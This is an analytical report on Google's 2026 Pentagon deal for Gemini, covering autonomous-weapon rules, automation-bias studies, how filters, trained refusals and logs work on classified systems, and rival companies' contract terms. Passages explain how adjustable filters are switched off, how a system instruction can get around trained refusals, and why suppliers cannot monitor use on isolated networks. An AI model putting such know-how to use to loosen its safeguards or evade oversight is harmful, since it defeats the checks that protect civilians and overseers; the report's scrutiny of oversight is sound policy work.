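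Suppose Gemini drafts a plan for striking the 12 launchers most likely to be real, with routes, weapons and timings. Four officers spend an afternoon checking it against the original intelligence. This is human control by any sensible definition. Its weakness is that reviewers mostly see what is in the draft. If Gemini overlooked a report that a nearby building had become a clinic, the officers would have to find that report themselves.

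In the last case, an officer launches a drone to attack any air defence radar it finds within a ten-kilometre square over the next two hours. The officer has chosen only a class of target and the drone selects the particular radar after launch, so it is an autonomous weapon and needs both rounds of senior approval unless the deputy secretary waives them. A live video link and a stop button would make it operator-supervised, but it would still need approval because the exemption for supervised weapons covers only defence.

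| Case | Under the directive | If oversight means approving each target | On Toh's reading of Google's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer approves ranked targets in seconds | Semi-autonomous, or outside the directive if the software only advises | Acceptable in form, doubtful in substance | Acceptable, perhaps even without the approval |
| Staff review a strike plan in full | Same | Acceptable | Acceptable |
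| Drone picks its target after launch | Autonomous, with two senior approvals | Not acceptable | Acceptable if the Pentagon considers the limits on the drone sufficient |

The result in the top row is odd. A radar-hunting drone gets two senior reviews, while a list from Gemini that an officer clicks through may get none, even though five seconds of human thought adds little to a machine's choice. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the same complaint about the directive, arguing that an operator can satisfy it by authorising a recommendation after merely scanning it.

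### How well people check a machine's advice

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested it on more than 500 people in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw a rapid series of images labelled as enemies or civilians, then had to say which label one of the images had carried. A robot then gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer. When the robot disagreed, most people switched. Accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% after it, the same as guessing.

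That resembles the situation of the officer with five seconds per launcher, but the participants were not trained officers, and the advice was designed to be worthless. A real targeting model would be right much more often, so following it would be more sensible and its occasional mistakes would be harder to catch.

More time and training don't necessarily solve the problem. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six cases, or over 12 minutes per case. The doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on using AI critically, and they were free to ignore the advice they received from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was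 small and in a different profession, but it suggests that even the officers reviewing a full strike plan would miss some of Gemini's errors.

Knowledge of AI may still help. The former Pentagon official Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Overreliance was greatest among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most.

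Experiments lasting an hour or two can't show what happens after months on the job. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a researcher's article in Tech Policy Press, reports that people get worse at detecting errors as they get used to highly automated work, especially when the drawbacks of questioning the system seem to outweigh the benefits of checking. The article gives no figures, but wartime targeting fits this description because an officer who doubts a target holds up a strike. An Israeli operator who approved targets chosen by an AI system in Gaza told +972 Magazine in 2024 that he spent 20 seconds on each and felt he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

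People also make serious targeting mistakes without AI, so the fair comparison is between an officer with a model and an officer without one. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks an AI system that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

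Ramos nevertheless opposes letting machines make the decision in ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to misidentify. His example supports using a model to raise doubts about a target, though the studies mostly point to the risk of relying on a model for the answer.

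### The five-second proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a fixed minimum of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the resulting strike. The group argues that with less time, human judgment is "presumptively unreliable" in many situations. It does not want to ban autonomy, which it considers too useful to give up.

The rule is attractive because an inspector could check compliance from a log, which nobody can do with "appropriate". It would also prevent the most cursory approvals. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim when they signed off an algorithm's denials in batches.

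But five seconds is too long for some defensive weapons. A missile travelling at one kilometre a second covers five kilometres in that time, and a ship under attack from several at once cannot wait that long. The directive already treats this kind of defence separately, and a five-second rule would need a similar exemption.

Five seconds is too short for most other decisions. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew, after its computer classified the plane as a missile. A British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, so the five-second minimum would not have saved the plane.

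A required wait also does not ensure that operators think, since they could watch a countdown and press the button at zero. At the pace Cameron Stanley gave for the Iran campaign, about 340 targets a day, the rule would take up only 28 minutes of one officer's day. That makes it easy to adopt, but also shows how little scrutiny it would guarantee. It would be more useful to plant known errors among the recommendations, as airports do with fake weapons in baggage scans, and measure how many the officers catch. Even if its officers always waited the required time, a unit that approved most of the planted errors would not have meaningful human oversight.

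### Whether Gemini could run on a drone

One reason to think Gemini would not be the part of a weapon that picks the target is that large language models are too big and too slow for most drones. Google does not publish the size of its leading Gemini models, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of memory, far more than a small drone's computer has. If the model takes two seconds to produce an output, a drone flying at 30 metres a second travels 60 metres in that time. A small computer vision model can recognise a vehicle many times a second on a much cheaper chip.

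Gemini's size is a good reason to doubt that it would steer a drone through its last few seconds of flight, but it could fill several other roles. It could run on a server and send the drone its targets by radio, unless the enemy jams the link. It could choose the targets before launch, or turn a commander's plain-language order into instructions for a drone swarm, which was the task in the contest Google left in February. It could also help engineers write the drone's software. Size is less of a barrier for smaller models. Google already makes a version of Gemini that runs on phones, though it is not known whether the April agreement covers it.

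The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't depend on where the computer is. If a server running Gemini chose the targets and a drone attacked them with no further input from a person, the two together could be an autonomous weapon system, even if the drone carried no language model.

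## What Google can see and control on a classified network

Whether Google would learn that Gemini was picking a drone's targets depends on where the model runs and who operates the computers. Several pieces of software handle a request before and after the model does, and different people can see or change each piece. On an isolated classified system, Google writes most of this software but may see none of the data that passes through it.

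### How a request passes through the system

Suppose a bomb disposal officer asks Gemini how the fuse of a particular roadside bomb works. The steps in this example follow Google's manuals for its commercial service, mainly Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*.

1. Access controls check who the officer is and whether that person may use the model.
2. An input filter checks the question. Customers cannot adjust this filter, which mostly catches child sexual abuse material.
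3. Gemini writes an answer or declines. If it declines, the cause is its training, in which Google taught it to turn down certain requests.
4. An output filter scores the answer and deletes it if the scores are too high.
5. The system records the request in a log, which may hold the full text or only the time and the user's name.

The adjustable part of the output filter covers hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and "dangerous content". For each category, the software scores the answer on how likely it is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be. It sorts both scores into four bands, from negligible to high, and the customer chooses the band at which blocking starts. Suppose the answer about the fuse scored medium for likelihood and high for severity, and the customer had chosen to block only high scores. Google's default method, which uses both scores, would block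 the answer, but an alternative method that uses likelihood alone would let it through.

These adjustable filters have been off unless the customer turns them on since Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information still apply.

Turning off a filter does not remove the refusals that Gemini learned in training. Google can change those by training a new version. A customer can sometimes get around them with a system instruction, which is text that the software puts before every request, such as a statement that all the users are qualified bomb disposal staff.

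### Who controls each layer

The table compares Google's public cloud, a cloud accredited for government data, and isolated hardware such as the "air-gapped" version of Google Distributed Cloud, which has no connection to the internet or to Google. The entries for government and isolated systems are partly inferred, because Google's manuals describe its products, not its contract with the Pentagon.

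| Layer | Public cloud | Government cloud | Isolated hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls | The customer decides who gets in | The customer, under government security rules | The customer's administrators |
| Fixed filters | Google sets and updates them | Google, probably with government approval for changes | Google writes them, but they change only when someone installs an update |
| Adjustable filters | The customer | The customer | The customer, perhaps with Google's help |
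| Trained refusals | Google, by releasing a new model | Google, but the government approves the new model | Google, but someone has to carry the new model in |
| Logs | The customer, and Google for some flagged requests | The customer, and cleared Google staff if the contract allows | The customer and whoever operates the machines |

Even in its public cloud, Google has limited visibility into its large customers' traffic. Automated software looks for abuse, and when it flags something, Google may store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days and have staff read them. This applies only to customers on Google Cloud's standard online terms. Customers with a Cloud Master Agreement, which large organisations typically sign, are exempt by default.

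Google is stricter with some rivals' models. Customers who use Anthropic's Claude Fable or OpenAI's GPT Astra through Google's cloud have to accept logging of every prompt and response for up to 30 days, unless the model's maker approves an exemption. So a supplier can monitor large customers if it makes monitoring a condition of sale. The Pentagon is one of the customers least likely to accept that condition, because it has secrets to protect and can turn to other suppliers.

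Google gets its commercial cloud accredited for government use, while its competitors run physically separate government clouds, according to Futurum Group (2025), an analyst firm whose brief Google distributes. For secret and top secret data, however, Google offers the isolated system.

Google cannot access that system from outside. Staff download the software from Google, carry it in on a portable drive and check that nobody has altered it on the way (Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*). Even the billing software runs on site, so the customer's usage does not appear in Google's regular online console (Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*). The customer can hold its own encryption keys and choose how long to keep logs (Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*).

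Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* separates infrastructure operators, who install updates and watch security alerts, from platform administrators, who manage users and can read logs. The administrators would normally work for the customer. Google or a partner company can act as the operator, and if Google does, some of its employees work inside the classified site. They would know how busy the machines were and might see security logs, but that is much less access than being able to read an analyst's questions.

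### What is known of the Pentagon's arrangement

Google told the Washington Examiner that it was providing "API access to our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure". The word "including" implies that some of the Pentagon's access runs on other infrastructure. This is possible because Google Cloud offers the Gemini API on customers' premises as well as from Google's own data centres.

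Leigh Palmer, a vice president at Google Public Sector, announced the secret-level accreditation in May 2025. In *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance* (Palmer, 2025), she wrote that Gemini was already available at the secret and top secret levels. She described the platform as "physically located and managed by Google", but also wrote that it let agencies "host, control, and manage" their own infrastructure, and that it could run in Google's data centres or in "forward deployed locations". Google would see much more on a platform it housed and managed than on one in a forward deployed location. Neither Google nor the Pentagon has disclosed which arrangement the April agreement uses.

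The reported talks about putting Google's own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), into classified sites were mainly about capacity. Gemini runs mostly on TPUs in Google's commercial cloud, and Tom's Hardware reported that Google had little classified computing infrastructure, while Amazon and Microsoft already ran substantial classified workloads. The site's headline says Google wanted "tight controls for TPUs", but the article describes contract language about surveillance and weapons, not technical controls built into the chips. Google would learn no more about the use of a TPU in a sealed facility than about the use of any other chip there, except that its technicians might have to visit more often to maintain it.

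By July 2026 Google was selling TPUs to ordinary companies for use on their own premises (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). Installing them for the Pentagon would therefore no longer be unusual, but nobody appears to have confirmed that Google has done so.

### The duty to help adjust safety filters

9to5Google published the fullest wording available, reporting that Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters" whenever the government asks. The quotation may come from The Information's summary rather than the contract. If the quotation is accurate, Google must help with adjustments but does not have to comply with every request.

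Critics read this as a promise to remove safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Alex Turner wrote on X that Google "commits to modify safety filters at government request" and called the deal "shameful". Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that the agreement's guardrails were "public relations language, not operational controls". Another specialist in the same article said a model's safety would become "a variable dial rather than a fixed standard". No reported clause requires any particular filter to stay on. In January, Hegseth also ordered officials to use models free of usage policies that limit lawful military applications, so they have reason to object to any filter that blocks a lawful task.

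The other reading is that the clause covers ordinary tuning. Google already lets every business customer adjust most of its filters, which are off by default. It designed its safeguards for the general public, and a military has legitimate reasons to ask about explosives, nerve agents and enemy air defences. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. A model that refused such requests on a classified network would be useless for some lawful work, and a medic who could not get an answer about nerve agent poisoning might lose a patient.

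The fixed filter for sensitive personal information shows why the two readings are hard to separate. Suppose a clerk at an embassy that is being evacuated wants Gemini to pull passport numbers from 3,000 scanned forms. If the filter blocked the answer, the Pentagon could reasonably ask Google to loosen it. The same change would make it easier for an intelligence unit to compile files on 3,000 protesters, because the filter checks only the text, which might look much the same in both cases.

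The broader reading seems slightly more likely, because Google would hardly have needed to promise anything if the clause covered only the filters that customers can already adjust. However, Pentagon staff might also need Google's help with routine settings on unfamiliar isolated machines. Most requests will probably be mundane under either reading, because most military work is. But if the Pentagon can ask Google to loosen a filter whenever it interferes with a lawful task, Google cannot rely on that filter to stop lawful uses it opposes.

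The phrase "settings and filters" would not naturally cover the refusals Gemini learned in training, and Google said the deal involved no custom model development, so those refusals are probably the safeguard Google keeps the most control over. Google could still weaken them without custom work by supplying a more permissive commercial version. Google Cloud lists a model called "Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive)", whose name suggests it refuses fewer cybersecurity requests than the standard one. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has access to it.

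### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon sought a change from OpenAI in what its models are trained to refuse. The disputed document released to The Intercept calls the models it describes "OpenAI Mission Models" and lists testing and refining them among OpenAI's deliverables.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something milder. If OpenAI cut a model's refusals of legitimate military questions from 200 in 1,000 to five, most people would call the new rate minimal, and the model might still refuse to help design a biological weapon. The document gives no figure and does not describe the requests in question.

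OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the phrase is in their contract, but OpenAI's denial is broader. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company "has never agreed" to such language. Jacob Bliss, for the Pentagon, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". His statement would also be true if the phrase had been in an earlier version that the two sides later replaced.

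The paperwork leaves some doubt. The document has the version number P00003, and a separate paper signed by both sides on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version with the same number. But a draft and a final text could easily share a number. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to Emil Michael, suggested there had been "stray voltage or wires crossing" in the release, promised a full account of the error and then stopped replying. The contract of 27 February keeps the heading about testing and refining mission models, but the government redacted everything beneath it.

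OpenAI's denial is probably correct, since it was specific and a signed copy could disprove it. But by saying it had rejected the phrase, OpenAI confirmed that the Pentagon had asked for such models. The Pentagon had the same reason to want them from Google, although no released document shows that it asked.

### What Anthropic learned about Minab

Anthropic's experience is the best public evidence of what a supplier finds out about how its model is used. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The military had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using a platform that ran Claude. More than three months later, Dario Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know what role Claude had played in the school strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude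 was used* (2026).

Amodei also said the use had not broken Anthropic's rules, because "a human made that final call, not Claude", as Amnesty International USA quotes him. If he did not know how the military had used Claude, he could not have known from Anthropic's own records that a person had reviewed the target. He was presumably relying on the Pentagon's general practice of having people approve strikes. That may be a fair assumption, but it means he was trusting the Pentagon to have kept to Anthropic's red line on weapons.

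Google might learn more than Anthropic did. Anthropic mostly reached the military through other companies' products, while Google can supply both the model and the machines it runs on. The strike also came the day after Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, when Pentagon officials had little reason to confide in Anthropic. But even while relations were good, Anthropic could not, for technical reasons, see what users typed into an installed copy of Claude.

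Asking how the Pentagon uses a model can also put a company's contract at risk. In February, *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei’s principled stand* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Anthropic's $200 million contract was in doubt after the company reportedly raised concerns about Claude's use in the Maduro raid. Officials cited the episode as a flashpoint in the dispute, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), even though Amodei had not objected to that use. A Google executive who wanted to ask about a particular operation would know how the Pentagon had reacted to Anthropic.

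### Other ways to oversee the use of a model

OpenAI describes a more active role for itself in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It says the Pentagon can use its models only through a cloud, where OpenAI runs and updates classifiers (programs that sort requests and answers by type) as part of a "safety stack" of filters and other checks. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

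The claim is plausible for bulk surveillance, because a classifier could pick up thousands of similar requests to profile Americans. A classifier would be much less useful for checking human control of weapons, because an officer reviews a strike list after the model has produced it. The request and answer on OpenAI's servers would be the same whether the officer then spent an hour reviewing each target or didn't review them at all.

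It is also unclear whether OpenAI's staff can read individual requests or see only a count of blocked ones. OpenAI published its claim while under heavy criticism, the day after it reached the agreement. The government redacted the contract's whole section on system oversight.

The cleared engineers may see more of the real work than anyone at OpenAI's headquarters. According to The Intercept, the contract lets OpenAI send them to "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. But their job is to help the military use the system, which makes inspecting it awkward, and they cannot pass classified details to executives without clearance. An engineer who saw a misuse could object on the spot or go to an inspector general, but the company's leaders might never learn about it.

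Google's 2025 agreement contains weaker tools: briefings from the Pentagon and joint tabletop exercises. An exercise where officers plan a strike with Gemini could teach Google a lot about how they expect to use it, and perhaps show that they accept its suggestions too quickly. But the exercises would use invented cases, and the Pentagon would choose which real ones to describe in its briefings. OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon planned a working group with AI companies and cloud providers for "ongoing dialogue" on privacy and national security, but the group it described includes no right for the companies to inspect anything.

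Khlaaf objects to relying on the companies at all. Under the 2025 agreements, they are asked to forecast the risks of their own products, which she considers a conflict of interest. She would prefer independent assessment. An outside auditor with clearance could read the logs, but the chance of finding misuse depends on how common it is. Suppose the auditor reads 1,000 random requests from a month's traffic. If one request in 10,000 is for a use that Google opposes, the auditor has less than a 10% chance of finding any. If a unit is profiling people in bulk and its requests make up a tenth of the traffic, the auditor has more than a 99% chance of finding at least one in just 50 random requests. Random audits are therefore much better at catching mass surveillance than at catching a single bad strike, which an auditor would have to investigate by starting from the strike itself.

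The Pentagon already has an inspector general with the legal power to demand its records. According to Google Cloud, Google's isolated systems can keep "immutable audit trails", meaning records that nobody can quietly edit. But the customer decides how long to keep logs, so they could be deleted before an inspector asks for them. The defense secretary can also stop an inspector general's audit to protect sensitive operations or intelligence, but must tell Congress why.

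Congress has had trouble getting answers even about Minab. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a limit on Hegseth's travel funds until he released the investigation into the strike, Amnesty International USA reported. The limit was in the committee's draft of the annual defence bill, so it could not take effect until the bill became law.

### What Google can verify

Google can test Gemini as thoroughly as it likes before delivery, including on any military test data the Pentagon shares under the 2025 agreement. After delivery, Google presumably knows which version it supplied and, from the bill, roughly how much the Pentagon uses it, but not what the Pentagon uses it for.

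If Pentagon staff administer the system, Google has to trust them on almost everything else. It cannot check that the filters are still set as agreed, that only authorised people use the model, or that an officer really considers each target. The employees who wrote to Sundar Pichai on the day of the signing were broadly right that harmful uses could happen "without our knowledge", a phrase the Washington Examiner quoted from their letter.

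Google could check the software without reading any secrets. In the version of Google Distributed Cloud that stays connected to Google, Gemini runs inside "confidential virtual machines", which keep data encrypted even while the computer is working on it, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. Such machines can usually also produce an attestation, a short report, signed by the chip, that contains a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. If the fingerprint matched the approved version's, Google would know that nobody had swapped the model or removed a filter covered by the fingerprint. Someone could carry the report out of an isolated site after a security check. It is not known whether the Pentagon's machines support this, and Google could not learn from a matching fingerprint what people had asked Gemini to do.

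Google would need the Pentagon's agreement to learn how Gemini is used. It could ask the Pentagon to keep logs for a minimum period and let a few cleared Google employees, or an auditor acceptable to both sides, read samples of them. It could also make a narrower request that would be harder to refuse, which is for the Pentagon to tell those employees whenever an investigation finds that Gemini contributed to civilian deaths. Under a similar rule, a few people at Anthropic would have learned of any part Claude played in the Minab strike once investigators had established it, even if Amodei could not have discussed it on television.

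## How the terms compare with those of OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic

OpenAI says it kept control of the safety filters around its models, while Google reportedly agreed to help adjust its own. OpenAI has published more of its contract for classified work than any other supplier, so its terms are the best comparison with Google's. Very little is public about xAI's agreement. Anthropic never accepted the Pentagon's new terms, but its chief executive published the two prohibitions it wanted to keep.

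In the table, "published" means that the company has released the wording or described the term on the record. "Reported" means that the information comes from journalists or other outsiders.

| | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic (terms it sought) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Reported: "any lawful government purpose" | Published: "all lawful purposes" | Reported: "all lawful use" | Published: broad military use with two exceptions |
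| Surveillance | Reported: "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance | Published: "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | Unknown | Published: no mass domestic surveillance |
| Weapons | Reported: "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control | Published: no independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Unknown | Published: no fully autonomous weapons |
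| Safety filters | Reported: Google helps to adjust them at the government's request | Published (OpenAI's account): OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Unknown | Reported: Anthropic built safeguards into Claude; unknown who could have changed them |
| Right to object | Reported: no veto over lawful operational decisions; unknown whether Google can terminate | Published (OpenAI's account): OpenAI could terminate after a breach | Unknown | Unknown |
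| How much is public | Reported: a few clauses | Published: several paragraphs; the rest is redacted or withheld | Reported: one phrase | Published: its demands; unknown: the drafts it rejected |

### OpenAI's February wording

OpenAI announced its agreement on 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired. It named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems, which score people on their behaviour. It then quoted part of the contract, which permits "all lawful purposes" and adds these limits:

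- The Pentagon will not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".
- It will not hand the system other high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a person.
- Intelligence staff who handle private information must follow the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other named laws and orders.
- They may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", but the sentence ends "as consistent with these authorities".
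- Domestic police work is off limits except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police, and other laws permit it.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which helped The Intercept sue for the contracts, criticized this text within days, writing that nothing in the language on autonomous weapons "does anything at all to constrain" the Pentagon's use of OpenAI's products. Warren quoted that criticism in her July letter to Google and six other suppliers.

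LASST is largely right about OpenAI's published clause, which forbids only what some other rule already forbids. No American law bans autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 lets a weapon attack without a person approving the target once senior officials have reviewed the weapon. OpenAI's contract would therefore allow its models to direct a drone that chooses which radar to attack, provided the drone had passed those reviews. But "anything at all" goes slightly too far, because if the Pentagon broke its own policy, it would also breach OpenAI's contract. Google could not claim a breach under a sentence that uses "should not".

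OpenAI says that besides the wording, it relies on supplying its models only through the cloud. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. That is a good argument for a drone that has lost its radio link, but it doesn't cover a server that picks targets and transmits them to the drone. The directive could still treat that server as part of an autonomous weapon.

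OpenAI also says that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and weapons "as they exist today", so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting its rules. The published paragraphs only partly support this. They cite the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence on human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date. This began to matter in practice in June, when the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

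OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon violated the terms, "as with any contract". But suppliers to the federal government don't have that right by default. The published paragraphs contain no termination clause, though OpenAI may well have negotiated one that it has not released.

### The March amendment

Much of the early criticism concerned data that the government buys. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that the law does not stop agencies from using AI to analyse this data. A ban that follows existing law would not stop them either. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* found nothing in OpenAI's contract to prevent a kind of lawful surveillance that Dario Amodei had warned about.

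"We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets," Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said, according to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. She maintained that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance but did not respond when asked where. Her colleague Boaz Barak also could not name a clause that did so. He said OpenAI and the Pentagon both interpreted the contract as ruling out bulk collection and analysis, and he promised more details within days.

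On 2 March OpenAI published two new sentences from its agreement with the Pentagon. Under the first, the Pentagon's staff "shall not" intentionally use the system to watch Americans in the United States. In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement, but that exclusion is not in the two sentences OpenAI quoted.

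The new wording is much firmer than February's because "shall not" imposes a duty. The ban covers all domestic surveillance of Americans, so applying it doesn't require deciding how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass". It also explicitly mentions purchased data.

OpenAI's wording also has weak points. The first sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws". Both sentences cover only intentional or deliberate acts, so they probably leave out Americans whose messages an agency collects while watching a foreigner. EFF, a digital rights group, called such terms "weasel words" that protect one side from accountability. According to Warren, Jessica Tillipman wrote on X the same day that "the govt can drive a truck through" the qualifications in OpenAI's terms.

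On a plain reading, OpenAI's amended contract forbids the earlier example, in which an intelligence unit buys location data on a million phones and has a model profile their owners. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that "consistent with applicable laws" limits the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. But agencies maintain that they may buy such data without a warrant, so the second sentence would prohibit almost nothing if it exempted every purchase they consider lawful. If anyone could bring the dispute to court, the court would have good reason to prefer the plain reading.

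The amendment did not change the language on weapons, so LASST's main objection still applies. The group published a second post on 3 March whose title included "We remain concerned".

Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had handled the original deal badly. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as calling it "opportunistic and sloppy". According to The Decoder, he also said that OpenAI did not yet fully understand what safeguards a secure deployment needs. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement, in which the company said it was "confident" that the Pentagon could not use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

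The contract that The Intercept obtained is dated 27 February, so it predates the March wording, which is public only because OpenAI posted it. An unpublished clause could qualify that wording.

### What is known of xAI's agreement

xAI signed before OpenAI and Google did. A defence official confirmed the deal to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), which reported that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. xAI did not respond to questions. Nobody has reported any exception for surveillance or weapons, but since only one phrase of the agreement has come out, that is weak evidence that it contains none.

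Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon in March for a copy of its contract with xAI. In *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026), her office complained that it was unclear what xAI had promised about security, data handling or safety controls, and whether the Pentagon had evaluated those promises. The letter cited reports that an NSA review had found security concerns with Grok that did not apply to other models. Those concerns are mainly about leaks and unsafe outputs, and they don't show what the contract lets the Pentagon do with Grok.

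xAI's conduct offers a small clue to its attitude. In February, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) described it as the only leading AI company bidding in the Pentagon's contest for autonomous drone software, apart from a limited OpenAI bid to translate voice commands. Bloomberg later reported that Anthropic and Google had also entered the drone swarm contest, so xAI was less unusual than it seemed.

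### What Anthropic had and what it asked to keep

Anthropic's two exceptions predated 2026. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the two uses "have never been included in our contracts", meaning that the contracts had never permitted them.

Accounts differ on where Anthropic's prohibitions were written. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) places them in Anthropic's terms of use, which the Pentagon asked the company to replace with "all lawful uses". Fortune (2026) reported that they were in the contract terms and that Anthropic had also built safeguards into Claude. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, describes explicit red lines in the contract, including a ban on autonomous weapons without a human in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.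 All three could be right if the contract incorporated the terms of use.

Anthropic's exceptions were narrower than some coverage implied. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and called partially autonomous weapons vital to defending democracy. He objected only to weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely", mostly because current models were too unreliable. He offered to help the Pentagon improve that reliability, but said it had not accepted. He might have accepted a weapon that a person watches and can stop. Anthropic's exception for weapons is therefore close in scope to Google's sentence about autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control.

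Unlike the other companies, Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would apply even to lawful uses. The Pentagon rejected any such limit, arguing, in Vincent's summary, that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes".

The Pentagon reportedly offered to respect Anthropic's red lines "as appropriate", which EFF considers another way for the Pentagon to keep its options open. Amodei said the last draft before the deadline had made "virtually no progress" on either red line, according to Fortune (2026). Two months later, Google signed an agreement that recommends against the same two uses but allows autonomous weapons with "appropriate" oversight. Google seems to have accepted terms close to those Anthropic rejected, though it is impossible to be certain without the rejected draft.

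OpenAI claimed that its agreement had "more guardrails" than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's. Whether it did depends on what counts as a guardrail. OpenAI may have kept more technical control, since it runs the cloud service, whereas Anthropic could not see into installed copies of Claude. But Anthropic's reported wording on weapons was stronger, because it did not depend on what Pentagon policy required.

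The March amendment also bears on Warren's question about whether the Pentagon gave other companies concessions that it had refused Anthropic. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei singled out the purchase of Americans' movement and browsing records. Four days later, the Pentagon had agreed to restrict the use of OpenAI's models on purchased data. If it had offered Anthropic nothing comparable, it was still willing to accept at least one such limit from another supplier. The words "consistent with applicable laws" may explain why, since they let the Pentagon present the limit as merely restating existing law.

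### Whether Google's terms are the most permissive

Nolan reported in May that legal experts considered Google's contract "the most permissive yet". Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who doubts that Google's named limits bind the Pentagon, held this view because of OpenAI's apparent guarantee about surveillance and because he read Google's contract as requiring the company to remove safeguards that block a lawful use. He saw no such requirement in what OpenAI had published. Axios drew the same contrast between the two companies' terms on safety settings.

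Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence, which should mean it is no better on any point and worse on at least one. That fits what is known about surveillance and filters. On weapons, it is true only if enforceable duties alone count. Google's reported wording on weapons is probably not binding, but it covers more cases, including target selection, than OpenAI's binding clause, which applies only where the Pentagon already requires human control.

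The comparison is provisional because it sets a leak against an advertisement. Somebody gave The Information a few phrases from Google's agreement, and that person may have picked the most alarming ones. OpenAI chose which paragraphs to publish, while under attack, and had every reason to pick the most reassuring. Bullock acknowledged that other parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine its assurances. (Nolan's article also has him noting that OpenAI had published a smaller portion of its contract than Google had. This is puzzling, since Google has published none of its text. He may have meant that the leak revealed more of the terms that matter.)

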